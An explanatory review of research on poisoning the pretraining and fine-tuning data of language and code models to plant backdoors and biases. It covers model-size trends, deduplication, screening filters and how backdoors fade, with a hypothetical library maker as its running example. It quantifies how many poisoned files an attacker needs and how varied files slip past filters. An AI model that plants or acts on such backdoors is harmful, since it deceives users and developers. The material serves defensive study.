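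*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, offers a fairly clean comparison of model sizes on a single corpus. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used only unpoisoned data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. This post-training consisted of fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 examples, safety training on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

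The backdoor made the agent issue a fixed command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The team tested two triggers. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of symbols that doesn't occur in normal text, and the ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, much like Halloway Maps in the PlotFern example.

Some poisoned documents stated in plain prose the rule connecting the trigger to the command, and others imitated conversations in which an assistant followed it. Those that stated the rule averaged about 200 tokens, judging by the counts and rates in the paper, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% of tokens corresponds to about 500,000 of them.

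The team drew 32 samples for each of about 1,000 test prompts. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one sample contained the command, and Pass@1 is the share of all samples that contained it. The table gives the results for the documents that stated the rule, measured after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three training runs with different random seeds, followed by the lowest and highest results.

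| Trigger | Model | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% (0.2 to 4.0) |

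The average rises with model size for both triggers, but results vary widely between seeds. With the ordinary string, the weakest 4-billion-parameter run scored higher than the strongest 1.7-billion-parameter run, but the ranges of the two smaller models overlap. With the rare string, the smallest and largest models are barely separated, at 3.6% and 3.8%.

How strong the effect of size looks depends on the measure. From the smallest model to the largest, Pass@32 for the ordinary string rises sevenfold, while Pass@1 rises more than seventyfold. Hits clustered on certain prompts, as in the code-completion studies. If every sample from the largest model had the same 1.8% chance of a hit with the rare string, Pass@32 would be about 44% instead of 10.5%.

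The trend wasn't visible at the end of pretraining. With the ordinary string, Pass@32 was 8.0% for the smallest model, 2.9% for the middle one and 30.2% for the largest, whose runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. These figures are hard to interpret because the models had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts. Fine-tuning raised Pass@32 to 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%, and the later stages changed it only slightly.

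The team hypothesizes that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may instead have learned the association better before post-training, and the tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

The form of the poison mattered even more than model size. With the same share of poisoned tokens, the largest model's final Pass@32 for the ordinary string was only 3.2% with imitation conversations, compared with 92.7% with documents that stated the rule. With imitation conversations and the rare string, all three final averages were 0.0%, showing no trend, although the paper reports that success rose with size in every configuration.

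Models trained without poison never issued the command. After post-training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-string tasks when the trigger was removed. Their average scores on general benchmarks stayed within one point of the clean models'. With the ordinary string, the backdoor also worked for file paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, so the largest model hadn't just memorised particular paths.

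The prompts with the ordinary string asked the agent to set something up, a task for which an agent might well download and run a script. The team deliberately left requests of this kind out of the prompts with the rare string, so the results don't show that ordinary strings are nine times as effective as rare ones. It's also unclear how much of the 92.7% depended on the company's name, because the controls the team describes don't include the setup requests with the name removed.

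### Fewer documents for the largest model

Half a million documents is a lot for one attacker, so the team tried fewer with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, keeping the corpus at 100 billion tokens. The table shows the results after all post-training.

| Poisoning rate by tokens | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
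| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Each row comes from a single run. The attack did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, by about six prompts in a thousand, which the team attributes to chance. A second set of prompts, with the trigger at a random position, produced the same unexpected order (22.4%, 0.4% and 1.7%), so the chance variation probably came from training rather than the choice of test prompts.

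The drop from 20.0% to 1.4% may also exaggerate the effect of using less poison. The 20.0% came from the most successful of the three runs at the full rate, and the least successful reached only 3.8%. With another seed, cutting the poison by a factor of 200 might have reduced the success rate by a factor of three instead of 14.

The 1.4% is still evidence that something survived, because the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

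These runs also put a rough limit on how much the larger model helped. With about 500,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 4.0%. The 4-billion-parameter model did better than that with the same number of documents and worse with 50,000, so it would have matched the smaller model's result with between 50,000 and 500,000 documents, less than a tenfold reduction. A single lucky or unlucky run could easily change this limit.

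### The same number of documents at each size

In an appendix, the team compares equal numbers of poisoned documents across model sizes, which is the closest they come to testing how the count depends on size. To save computing time, they trained each model on its own Chinchilla-optimal corpus. The table shows Pass@32 after all post-training. It includes the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare string described above, because 100 billion tokens was also the optimal amount for that model.

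| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 4B, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not reported |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | not reported | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary string | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary string | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not reported |

The row with 50,000 documents doesn't fit any simple explanation. If larger models needed fewer documents despite their larger corpora, the 4-billion-parameter model should have had the highest rate. If all three models needed the same number of documents, their rates should have been similar. If the documents' share of the corpus mattered, the smallest model should have had the highest rate, because the documents made up 0.07% of its corpus and only 0.01% of the largest model's.

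The 20.8% is also surprisingly high compared with the main experiment, where the best run for a model of the same size reached only 9.4%. That model was trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents in a corpus two and a half times as large, so the attack should have worked better there whether its success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. The smaller amount of clean pretraining could have helped the attack in the appendix run, but an unusually favourable seed is probably the main reason. All the runs in the table used a single seed, so they can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed rises or falls with model size.

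The results for 250 documents are more informative about how low the count can go. With no hits in about 1,000 prompts, the true Pass@32 is probably below 0.3%. So 250 documents had almost no effect on any of the models tested, although Souly and colleagues found that the same number was enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. Their documents were about eight times as long, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. But 2,500 of the short documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the long ones, and they produced a Pass@32 of between 0% and 1.4%. The gibberish models also had no post-training that could have weakened the backdoor.

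### Copied prompts and brand preferences

An earlier comparison on a single corpus gave less consistent results. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained five models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, and then turned them into chatbots. One of their backdoors made the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal confidential instructions. This backdoor worked slightly worse than a handwritten request for the same text on the smallest model, but noticeably better on the larger ones.

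Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern with size for their other three attacks, which planted gibberish, compliance with harmful requests, and preferences that appear without a trigger. For gibberish, a tenth of the poison worked about as well as the full amount at every size. The full amount was evidently more than any of the models needed, so size could make little difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training the models further might have revealed clearer patterns.

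Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) later studied untriggered preferences in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted a preference for one well-known company over a rival, which is close to what the makers of PlotFern want. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter and fixed the poisoning rate at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. They then compared pairs of statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and counted how often the model gave the higher probability to the statement favouring the attacker's choice.

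At the 0.1% rate, poisoning raised this score by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. At 0.001%, the increase grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. But the largest model's corpus was 20 times the size of the smallest's, so at the same rate it contained 20 times as much poison.

Because the rates are a factor of ten apart, some small models can be paired with large models that were trained on about the same amount of poison. The amounts below are calculated from the model sizes and rates.

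| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 65M: +9.5 points | 709M: +11.1 points |
| about 560,000 | 150M: +16.0 points | 1.3B: +11.2 points |
| about 2.7 million | 65M: +18.6 points | 709M: +17.6 points |
| about 5.6 million | 150M: +20.1 points | 1.3B: +18.7 points |

The larger model in each pair had roughly ten times as much clean text, but the effect was usually similar. The last two rows aren't very informative because the effect levels off at around 20 points. In the other two rows, the larger model showed a slightly stronger effect once and a clearly weaker one once. Each score rests on only 60 test comparisons (20 for each of three pairs of companies), so chance alone should produce differences of a few points.

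These pairs suggest that when the model and corpus grow together, the amount of poison needed grows much more slowly than the corpus, even without a trigger. They don't show whether the extra clean text had little effect or whether the larger models offset it by learning more from the poison. The web text may also have contained few direct comparisons of the companies to counteract the poison, whereas clean code for a common programming task would contain far more competing examples.

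After fine-tuning on clean instructions, larger models kept less of the planted preference, the opposite of the result in the agent study. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Larger models may also learn more from the clean examples.

Model size also has a mixed effect on general damage. Halder and colleagues fitted a power law in which both constants were higher for larger models. A higher *C* means more damage, but a higher exponent *a* means less, especially at low poisoning rates. If the trend held at low enough rates, the same share of poison would damage larger models less than small ones.

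### Fine-tuning models of up to 72 billion parameters

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) compared 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. The nonzero rates correspond to 25, 50, 75 and 100 poisoned examples, or 125 to 500 exposures over the five passes.

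One of the three tasks was a code backdoor. Its training examples contained secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a cross-site-scripting weakness when the prompt gave 2025. The other two tasks trained the models to help with harmful requests and to write negatively about a politician. The researchers scored the responses for the planted behaviour and for quality, then measured how much the score had changed since before fine-tuning.

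The table shows the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in model size after five passes, assuming the regression uses the natural logarithm. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.

| Planted behaviour | Range of the score | Change for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | 0 to 1 | +0.15 | 0.001 |
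| Hostility towards a politician | −1 to 1 | +0.09 | 0.022 |
| Vulnerable code in 2025 | −1 to 1 | +0.06 | 0.129 |

The effect of model size was smallest and least certain for code. Going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters would raise the code score by about 0.09 on a two-unit scale, and the evidence for this is suggestive at best (p = 0.129). OpenAI's models add little evidence because most of them didn't learn the code backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini, which is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, learned it, to a moderate degree and with 100 poisoned examples.

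Google's Gemma 2 series seemed to show the reverse trend, with larger versions less susceptible. When the researchers excluded it, the trend for code became statistically significant after every pass except the first. However, they excluded it because it looked different, and removing the series that fits a trend least usually strengthens the trend. They suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because of how Google trained the smaller versions, or because the smallest version is unusually easy to poison.

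These scores are hard to convert into counts. If the score increases by *β* for each unit of ln *M* and by *b* for each unit of ln *p*, where *p* is the number of poisoned examples, then the number needed for a given score is proportional to *M*^(−*β*/*b*). A larger model could need far fewer examples even if size has little effect on the score, as long as adding poison also has little effect. Bowen and colleagues tabulate *β* but not *b*. They found no general sign that the effect of size depends on the poisoning rate, but they tested no rate below 0.5%, and a few hundred files would be a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus.

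Other fine-tuning studies are less consistent. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that, after the same poisoning, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But as Bowen and colleagues point out, in a second experiment in that paper, an 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the two smaller ones. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a plain backdoor worked reliably only in the smallest of three models, which had half a billion parameters.

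*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent trend with model size between 1 and 4 billion parameters. With 1% of the data poisoned, one attack succeeded in 64% to 72% of cases across three models. The models came from different families, so their other differences could easily hide a modest effect of size.

### Why larger models may need fewer examples

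The usual explanation, which Bowen and colleagues also mention, is that larger models are more sample-efficient. They need fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy, and a poisoned file is another training example. Research on ordinary facts makes this plausible. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that a model acquires knowledge only if that knowledge appears often enough in the training data, and that this threshold frequency has a power-law relationship with model size. If the same holds for a planted rule, a fixed amount of poison could be below the threshold for a small model and above it for a larger one.

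Larger models may be easier to poison for reasons besides sample efficiency. Bowen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might remove safety training more easily from larger models. That could affect compliance with harmful requests, but it has little to do with recommending a charting library. Some behaviours may also be too difficult for a small model. In that case, the success rate rises with size because the larger model is more capable, and no number of poisoned files would bring the small model up to the same level.

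Even if sample efficiency is the right explanation, it should help an attacker less when a lot of clean code competes with the poisoned files, because a larger model also learns more from each clean file. In the frequency model, greater efficiency would lower the minimum number of poisoned files, but not the number needed to compete with clean code. Krestnikov's larger models, for instance, still split almost evenly between two equally frequent answers. The makers of PlotFern would therefore gain little from a larger model, while a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere else might need fewer files.

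There is little direct evidence for code models. When Aghakhani and colleagues compared two sizes of CodeGen, attacks succeeded slightly less often on the larger one. The largest model in the agent study had 4 billion parameters, and its team notes that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger. The team expects those models to be at least as vulnerable because it saw no sign of the trend levelling off. But the trend is based on three model sizes, and Pass@32 for the ordinary string is already close to its maximum.

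The agent also only had to reproduce a fixed command. The team leaves open whether an attack that plants security flaws tailored to each program would be as durable. A larger model might be better at tailoring flaws, which would make the attack more useful without necessarily reducing the number of poisoned files needed.

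## Deduplication and screening: how many poisoned files remain

The poison counts reported so far don't include files that developers discard before training. If a share *v* of the published files survives, an attacker needs to publish about *N* / *v* files to get *N* into the training data. To get 250 files in, the attacker would need to publish about 500 if half survive, or 25,000 if one in a hundred does.

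### How developers find duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Identical files always get the same fingerprint. *Granite Code Models* (2024), a paper on IBM's open code models, describes computing a fingerprint for every file and removing files whose fingerprints match. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so some developers standardise the code first. *Code2Doc* (2025), for example, describes a pipeline that strips comments and extra whitespace from functions before comparing them.

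Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. Developers usually split each file into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of tokens, and compare the two sets of shingles. The Jaccard similarity of sets *A* and *B* is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

A file of 1,500 tokens contains 1,496 five-token shingles. Replacing one token in the middle changes five shingles. If no shingle occurs twice, the two versions share 1,491 of 1,501 distinct shingles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.993.

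A corpus of 528 million files has about 10^17 pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash reduces the computation needed. A hash function assigns a number to every shingle, and the developer keeps only the smallest number for each file. Every distinct shingle in a pair of files is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two files' smallest numbers match exactly when both files contain that shingle, so the probability of a match is *s*. Repeating this with a few hundred hash functions gives each file a short list of numbers, called its signature.

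Locality-sensitive hashing then selects the pairs worth comparing. It divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and puts two files in the same bucket if they agree on a whole band. They agree on a given band with probability *s*^*r*, and they miss each other in all the bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. So the chance that two files of similarity *s* are compared is

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

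The pipeline in *UltraData-Code* uses shingles of five tokens and 255 hash values, arranged in 17 bands of 15. With *r* = 15 and *b* = 17, the formula gives these values:

| Similarity of two files | Chance of sharing at least one band |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 98% |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% |

The chance that two files land in the same bucket rises steeply around a similarity of 0.8. Two versions that differ in one token would almost always share a bucket, while two programs that do the same job with different code hardly ever would.

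Granite's developers then calculated the actual similarity of files in the same bucket and treated 0.7 or more as duplication. The pipeline in *UltraData-Code* skips this check and counts two files as near-duplicates if they share one, two or three bands, depending on the file type. Requiring three bands rather than one lowers the chance of a match at a similarity of 0.9 from 98% to 71%. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that switching from single tokens with a threshold of 0.85 to five-token shingles with a threshold of 0.7 removed another 16% to 20% of files.

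### What is left of 160 files

Aghakhani and colleagues created their 160 poisoned files by making sixteen copies of each of ten base files. The copies were identical in two of the three attacks and slightly different in the third, TrojanPuzzle. Near-deduplication would presumably group each set of sixteen together, and the number of poisoned files left would depend on what the developer does with each group.

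*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes two policies that are both in use. One keeps a single file from each group of duplicates, and the other deletes the whole group. The pipeline in *UltraData-Code* keeps half of each group, rounded up.

| Treatment of near-duplicates | Poisoned files left of 160 |
|---|---|
| No deduplication | 160 |
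| Keep half of each group | 80 |
| Keep one file per group | 10 |
| Delete the whole group | 0 |

These numbers are calculated, not measured. Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicates from their GitHub collection before they made the 160 poisoned files, then trained on all of those files.

In practice, fewer than ten might remain. Researchers usually make poisoned files by altering real ones, and the original would probably be in the corpus as well. If it is similar enough to be grouped with the poisoned copies, a developer who keeps one file per group might keep the original. *UltraData-Code* describes ranking the files in a group first by the popularity of their repositories, which favours an established project over a new account. Debenedetti and colleagues, who were concerned with privacy, point out that under deduplication, whether one publisher's file is kept depends on what other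 people have published.

Deduplication would shrink Yan and colleagues' set of 160 files less. The set contains 20 originals and seven insecure copies of each, so keeping one file at random from each group would leave 20 files. On average, 17 or 18 of them would be insecure.

### Poison without near-duplicates

An attacker could write more varied files, so it matters whether the attacks work only because of the copies. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) tested this in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*. They fine-tuned CodeGen models on about three gigabytes of Python code and planted several security weaknesses, each tied to a trigger such as a licence notice. In the standard version of each attack, they made slightly different copies of 40 base files until they reached the desired poisoning rate. A 2% rate, apparently measured by number of files, took 210 copies of each base file,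 or 8,400 files in total.

For the comparison, the researchers kept the poisoning rate at 2% but used much more varied source material, so that hardly any two poisoned files were alike. They repeated six attacks that had worked on the 350-million-parameter model and measured the share of all samples that contained the insecure code when the trigger was present. Four attacks still counted as successful, with rates of 46% to 64%, compared with 57% to 68% when the poisoned files were near-duplicates. The other two, which had started at 41% and 17%, fell the most.

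Rubel and colleagues doubt that the missing near-duplicates caused the decline. Their new method combined functions that don't normally appear together, and the model may have learned less from these unusual files. With the varied poison, the model also wrote insecure code at least once for more of the prompts without the trigger, so the behaviour had become less specific to the trigger.

Thousands of varied files therefore worked nearly as well as thousands of near-copies. Deduplication would make this kind of attack harder but would not prevent it. The test did not establish whether ten varied files, or 160, would have been enough.

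Copies do seem to have some effect, based on another set of runs. For two TrojanPuzzle-type attacks, the team varied the poisoning rate by changing only the number of copies of the same 40 base files. The numbers of copies per file at the two lower rates are calculated from the 210 used at 2%.

| Poisoning rate | Copies of each base file | Path traversal | Weak password hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
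| 0.2% | about 21 | 13% | 32% |
| 1% | about 105 | 64% | 65% |
| 2% | 210 | 66% | 68% |

Models fine-tuned on clean data produced the insecure code in at most 3% of samples. Removing nine-tenths of the copies greatly weakened both attacks, but removing half made almost no difference. A developer who discards half of the poison may therefore gain nothing if the attacker supplied more than the attack needed. Reducing each set of copies to a single file would leave 40 poisoned files here, well below the lowest number tested.

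Copies may be more useful for indirect attacks like these, in which the model has to work out what changes between versions. In preliminary tests of another such attack, Rubel and colleagues found that several variants of each base file worked better than entirely different files. A preference for PlotFern is much simpler, and varied programs that import PlotFern would probably teach that preference at least as well as copies.

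### Clean copies disappear too

Deduplication can also help an attacker, because it removes clean code. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) examined ten datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies. Keeping one file from each remaining group of near-duplicates would have shrunk the datasets by 4.7% to 68.7%. The highest figure comes from a dataset of single functions, which people copy more often than whole files. Many of the duplicates he inspected were configuration files, boilerplate or different versions of the same file.

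Code that occurs *c* times counts *c* times in the average error that training minimises. If deduplication removes a share *d* of the corpus, the weight of a file without near-duplicates rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *d*).

Near-deduplication roughly halved the Stack v2, so a file with no near-duplicates ended up with about twice its original share of the corpus by size. In the datasets that Allamanis examined, such a file's share would grow by a factor of 1.05 to 3.2.

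This matters for an untriggered bias, where poisoned files compete with clean ones. Suppose a corpus contains 14,400 ordinary chart programs and 1,600 that use PlotFern, a 10% share. The developer removes half of the ordinary programs as near-duplicates, perhaps copies of one tutorial. PlotFern's share then rises to 18% if its programs are all different, but falls to 1.4% if they are sixteen copies each of 100 programs.

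Repeated code has more weight in the average, and models are also much more likely to memorise it. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this memorisation is one reason developers deduplicate. Allamanis had seen a similar effect in a small neural model that predicted the next token. Its test scores benefited more from duplicates shared between the training and test data as he increased its capacity. Today's models are vastly larger, so widely copied clean code should strongly influence them if the copies stay in the corpus. Deduplication removes that advantage for established libraries.

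As an alternative to deleting duplicates, Allamanis suggests giving each of *c* copies a weight of 1/*c* during training, so that sixteen copies would count as much as one file. This would have the same effect on competition as keeping one file per group, but would preserve some useful variation in the training data.

For a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere else, the removal of clean copies should hardly matter.

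### How much planted text survives a web pipeline

Outsiders have difficulty measuring how much planted text survives a whole pipeline, but Graf and colleagues estimated it for comments on web pages. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced real comments with planted texts that averaged 37.5 words. Then they applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. They did this offline and posted nothing to real sites.

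| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and the like | 28.8% |
| The page passes the tests for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

A comment posted on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, so an attacker would need about 6,300 successful comments to add 250 poisoned documents. If the attacker picks pages at random and most have no comment section, this would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

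The filters did not specifically catch the planted text. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their natural comments, and the difference was not significant. Most pages evidently failed for reasons unrelated to the comment. Deduplication had no effect on survival, presumably because it compared whole pages, and a short comment changes a long page very little.

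Graf and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer has a model rewrite the documents. Rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison, such as gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims that favoured one brand over another. A library preference resembles those claims, so it would probably survive rewriting fairly often too.

The 0.13% estimate shouldn't be applied to code. An attacker can publish a repository without finding someone else's page that accepts comments, and no extraction tool has to separate the poisoned text from menus and advertisements. Instead of tests for English and a classifier for web text, code pipelines use checks such as licence checks, language detection and filters for generated files. Some code corpora, like Seed-Coder's, also include web pages, and the estimate may be roughly right for those pages.

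Source files could survive at a much higher rate. The StarCoder2 team kept 99% of its deduplicated Python files for the largest model and 40% of its Java files. At those rates, an attacker would need about 253 poisoned Python files or 620 Java files to get 250 into the final corpus, counting only files that had passed the earlier filters. Selecting by popularity would be stricter. *SantaCoder* reports that over 40% of the files in its data had no GitHub stars, which users give to repositories to show approval, so requiring even one star would exclude those files.

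Files in the same repository also tend to be kept or removed together, since they share a licence, an owner and a star count. If an attacker puts 250 files in one repository with a 40% chance of inclusion, either all of them enter the corpus or none do. The average is 100 files, the same as if each file were screened independently, but the developer faces a 40% chance of taking in all 250.

Estimating each step separately and then multiplying the estimates is the main thing that carries over from web pages to code. Even for the web, the result depends on one pipeline and on Common Crawl as a stand-in for the crawlers that companies use.

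### Screening for the poison itself

General quality filters aren't designed to find poison, but Rubel and colleagues tried some methods that are. A scanner with rules for known weaknesses flagged nearly all openly insecure files in most of their tests, but almost none of the disguised ones. Such a scanner would not help against PlotFern's makers, whose programs contain nothing insecure.

They also tested spectral signatures, a method that trains a model on the suspect data and removes the files with the most unusual internal representations. It seemed to work quite well on the standard attacks. Discarding the most unusual 2% of files removed more than half of the poison, and discarding about 3% removed 80%. Removing every poisoned file required discarding about 4% of the data in two cases and 85% in another.

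When Rubel and colleagues ran the method on poison without near-duplicates, discarding 2% of the data removed only about 1.6% of the poisoned files, slightly fewer than random selection would have removed. They conclude that the method had mostly been detecting near-duplicates, which ordinary deduplication would have removed anyway. The benefits of the two steps therefore can't simply be added together. The team tested only one internal layer of the model. Another might have worked better, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

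Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, also found existing defences inadequate. Static analysis missed disguised code, and neither asking a language model to spot the poison nor clustering by internal representation reliably separated poisoned files from clean ones. Their tool, CodeTracer, can start only after a user has reported an insecure suggestion, and it then looks for the training files responsible.

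CodeTracer first has a language model summarise the unsafe behaviour in the reported suggestion. It then retrieves the 500 training files whose functions most resemble the insecure code. Finally, the language model compares each file with the summary and decides whether the file shows the same behaviour. The user doesn't have to know anything about the attack, and the only record of the training process the developer needs is the data.

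The team tested CodeTracer on fine-tuning sets with 80,000 clean Python files. Across eight attacks and three weaknesses, it missed between 0% and 3% of the poisoned files. The ten other tracing methods each missed at least 17%, and most missed well over half. At 3%, about five of 160 poisoned files would remain. This is a modest extrapolation, since the team varied the number of poisoned files from 40 to 320 for most attacks and reports that accuracy stayed high.

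Five files would probably do little harm. Removing the files that CodeTracer identified left the attack success rate at 3% or lower in every case. The tool also traced the poison accurately among eight million clean files, and each search took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

The default set-up used 20 poisoned files for most attacks, apparently one version of each of 20 base files, and 140 for TrojanPuzzle. Gao and colleagues report that the attacks manipulated the models effectively. If so, the simpler attacks need far fewer than 160 files in a set of this size. Deduplication might not have reduced the number of poisoned files, since the 20 files were not copies of one another.

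CodeTracer's accuracy calls for some caution. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, a news report on the study, points out that the three weaknesses are common in ordinary code. A low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files include such innocent examples. The article also notes that the same language model, GPT-4.1, writes the summary and judges the files. Gao and colleagues did repeat one of their three cases with several other models, including an open one, and got similar results.

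The larger limitation is that someone has to notice and report the bad suggestion. A programmer may recognise disabled certificate checks as a fault, but few would report a tool for suggesting PlotFern. Even if someone did, CodeTracer would search for files that use PlotFern to draw charts, and the makers' programs use it in the same way as real users' programs.

### Why a small count calls for high recall

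The share of poisoned files that a filter finds is called its recall, *R*. It equals one minus the false negative rate. If an attack needs *N* files in the training data and nothing else removes any, the attacker has to publish

*N* / (1 − *R*).

A filter therefore multiplies the number of files an attacker must plant by the same factor whether the attack needs a fixed count or a fixed share, but the starting number differs. The next table compares a fixed count of 250 files with a hypothetical fixed share of 0.1% of the files in a corpus the size of StarCoder2's.

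| Recall of the filter | Files to publish for a fixed count of 250 | Files to publish for a fixed share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 528,000 |
| 50% | 500 | about 1.1 million |
| 90% | 2,500 | 5.3 million |
| 97% | about 8,300 | 17.6 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 528 million |

If poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data, the attacker already needs a very large number of files, and even a mediocre filter makes the attack impractical. If it requires only a fixed number of files, one person could still get enough of them past a filter that catches 90%, using a program that generates varied files. The filter's recall would have to be well above 99% before the attacker needed as many files as in the fixed-share case with no filter.

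High recall usually comes with false alarms. CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files in one test, or 0.05%. At that rate, a filter would flag about 264,000 clean files in a corpus of 528 million, compared with at most 250 poisoned ones. Only about one flagged file in a thousand would be poisoned, and the proportion would fall as the corpus grew. A developer could discard all the flagged files automatically and lose only about 0.05% of the data, but there would be too many for people to check by hand.

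The formula also assumes that a filter catches each poisoned file independently, so that one with 97% recall removes 97% of every attacker's files. Files from the same attacker are often alike, so a filter may remove nearly all of them or none. Average recall on known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how many files of a new kind would get through. When Rubel and colleagues changed how they built the poisoned files, the recall of spectral signatures fell from over 50% to under 2%.

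## What later training leaves of the effect

At the end of pretraining, every model that Souly and colleagues had trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents produced gibberish after the trigger. Developers train a model further before deploying it. They may first continue pretraining on other data. They then fine-tune the model on example conversations, train it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well or pass tests. Someone who plants files on GitHub may have no influence over these later stages.

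An attacker therefore has to consider both how many poisoned files it takes to install an effect and how many it takes for the effect to last until people use the model. Most counts reported for pretraining are of the first kind.

### After the last poisoned file

If 250 poisoned files are scattered at random through a corpus, they appear on average about 0.4% of the training run apart. On average, only about 0.4% of the run remains after the last one, so the backdoored models had almost no further training that could weaken the backdoor.

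To study forgetting, the team used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and the backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They planted the backdoor using three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches until the trigger worked almost every time, then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, and by different amounts for the three mixtures. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The team doesn't claim to know what makes a backdoor last, since they tested only three cases.

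In another run, they gave the nearly finished model five fully poisoned batches, then completed the original training schedule with about 1,000 clean batches. The success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. If this continued, the backdoor could persist through a lot of clean training. But the clean part of this run was less than 1% of Pythia's full pretraining, and the learning rate was at its lowest, so each batch changed the model very little. Poison introduced only at the halfway point of pretraining is followed by about 70 times as much clean training, much of it at higher learning rates.

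Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a string that only resembled the trigger. This soon stopped, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. The benign examples in *SilentCall* similarly helped confine the planted behaviour to its trigger. This is probably bad for the makers of PlotFern, because an untriggered bias consists entirely of changed behaviour on ordinary prompts, which may be what clean training corrects first.

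Less of the effect survived in fine-tuning. When the team put all the poisoned samples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, further training on about 100,000 samples of harmless instructions reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned samples the team had used. Those instructions were unrelated to the harmful requests that the backdoor was meant to make the model answer, so later training can apparently erase a behaviour without including examples that contradict it.

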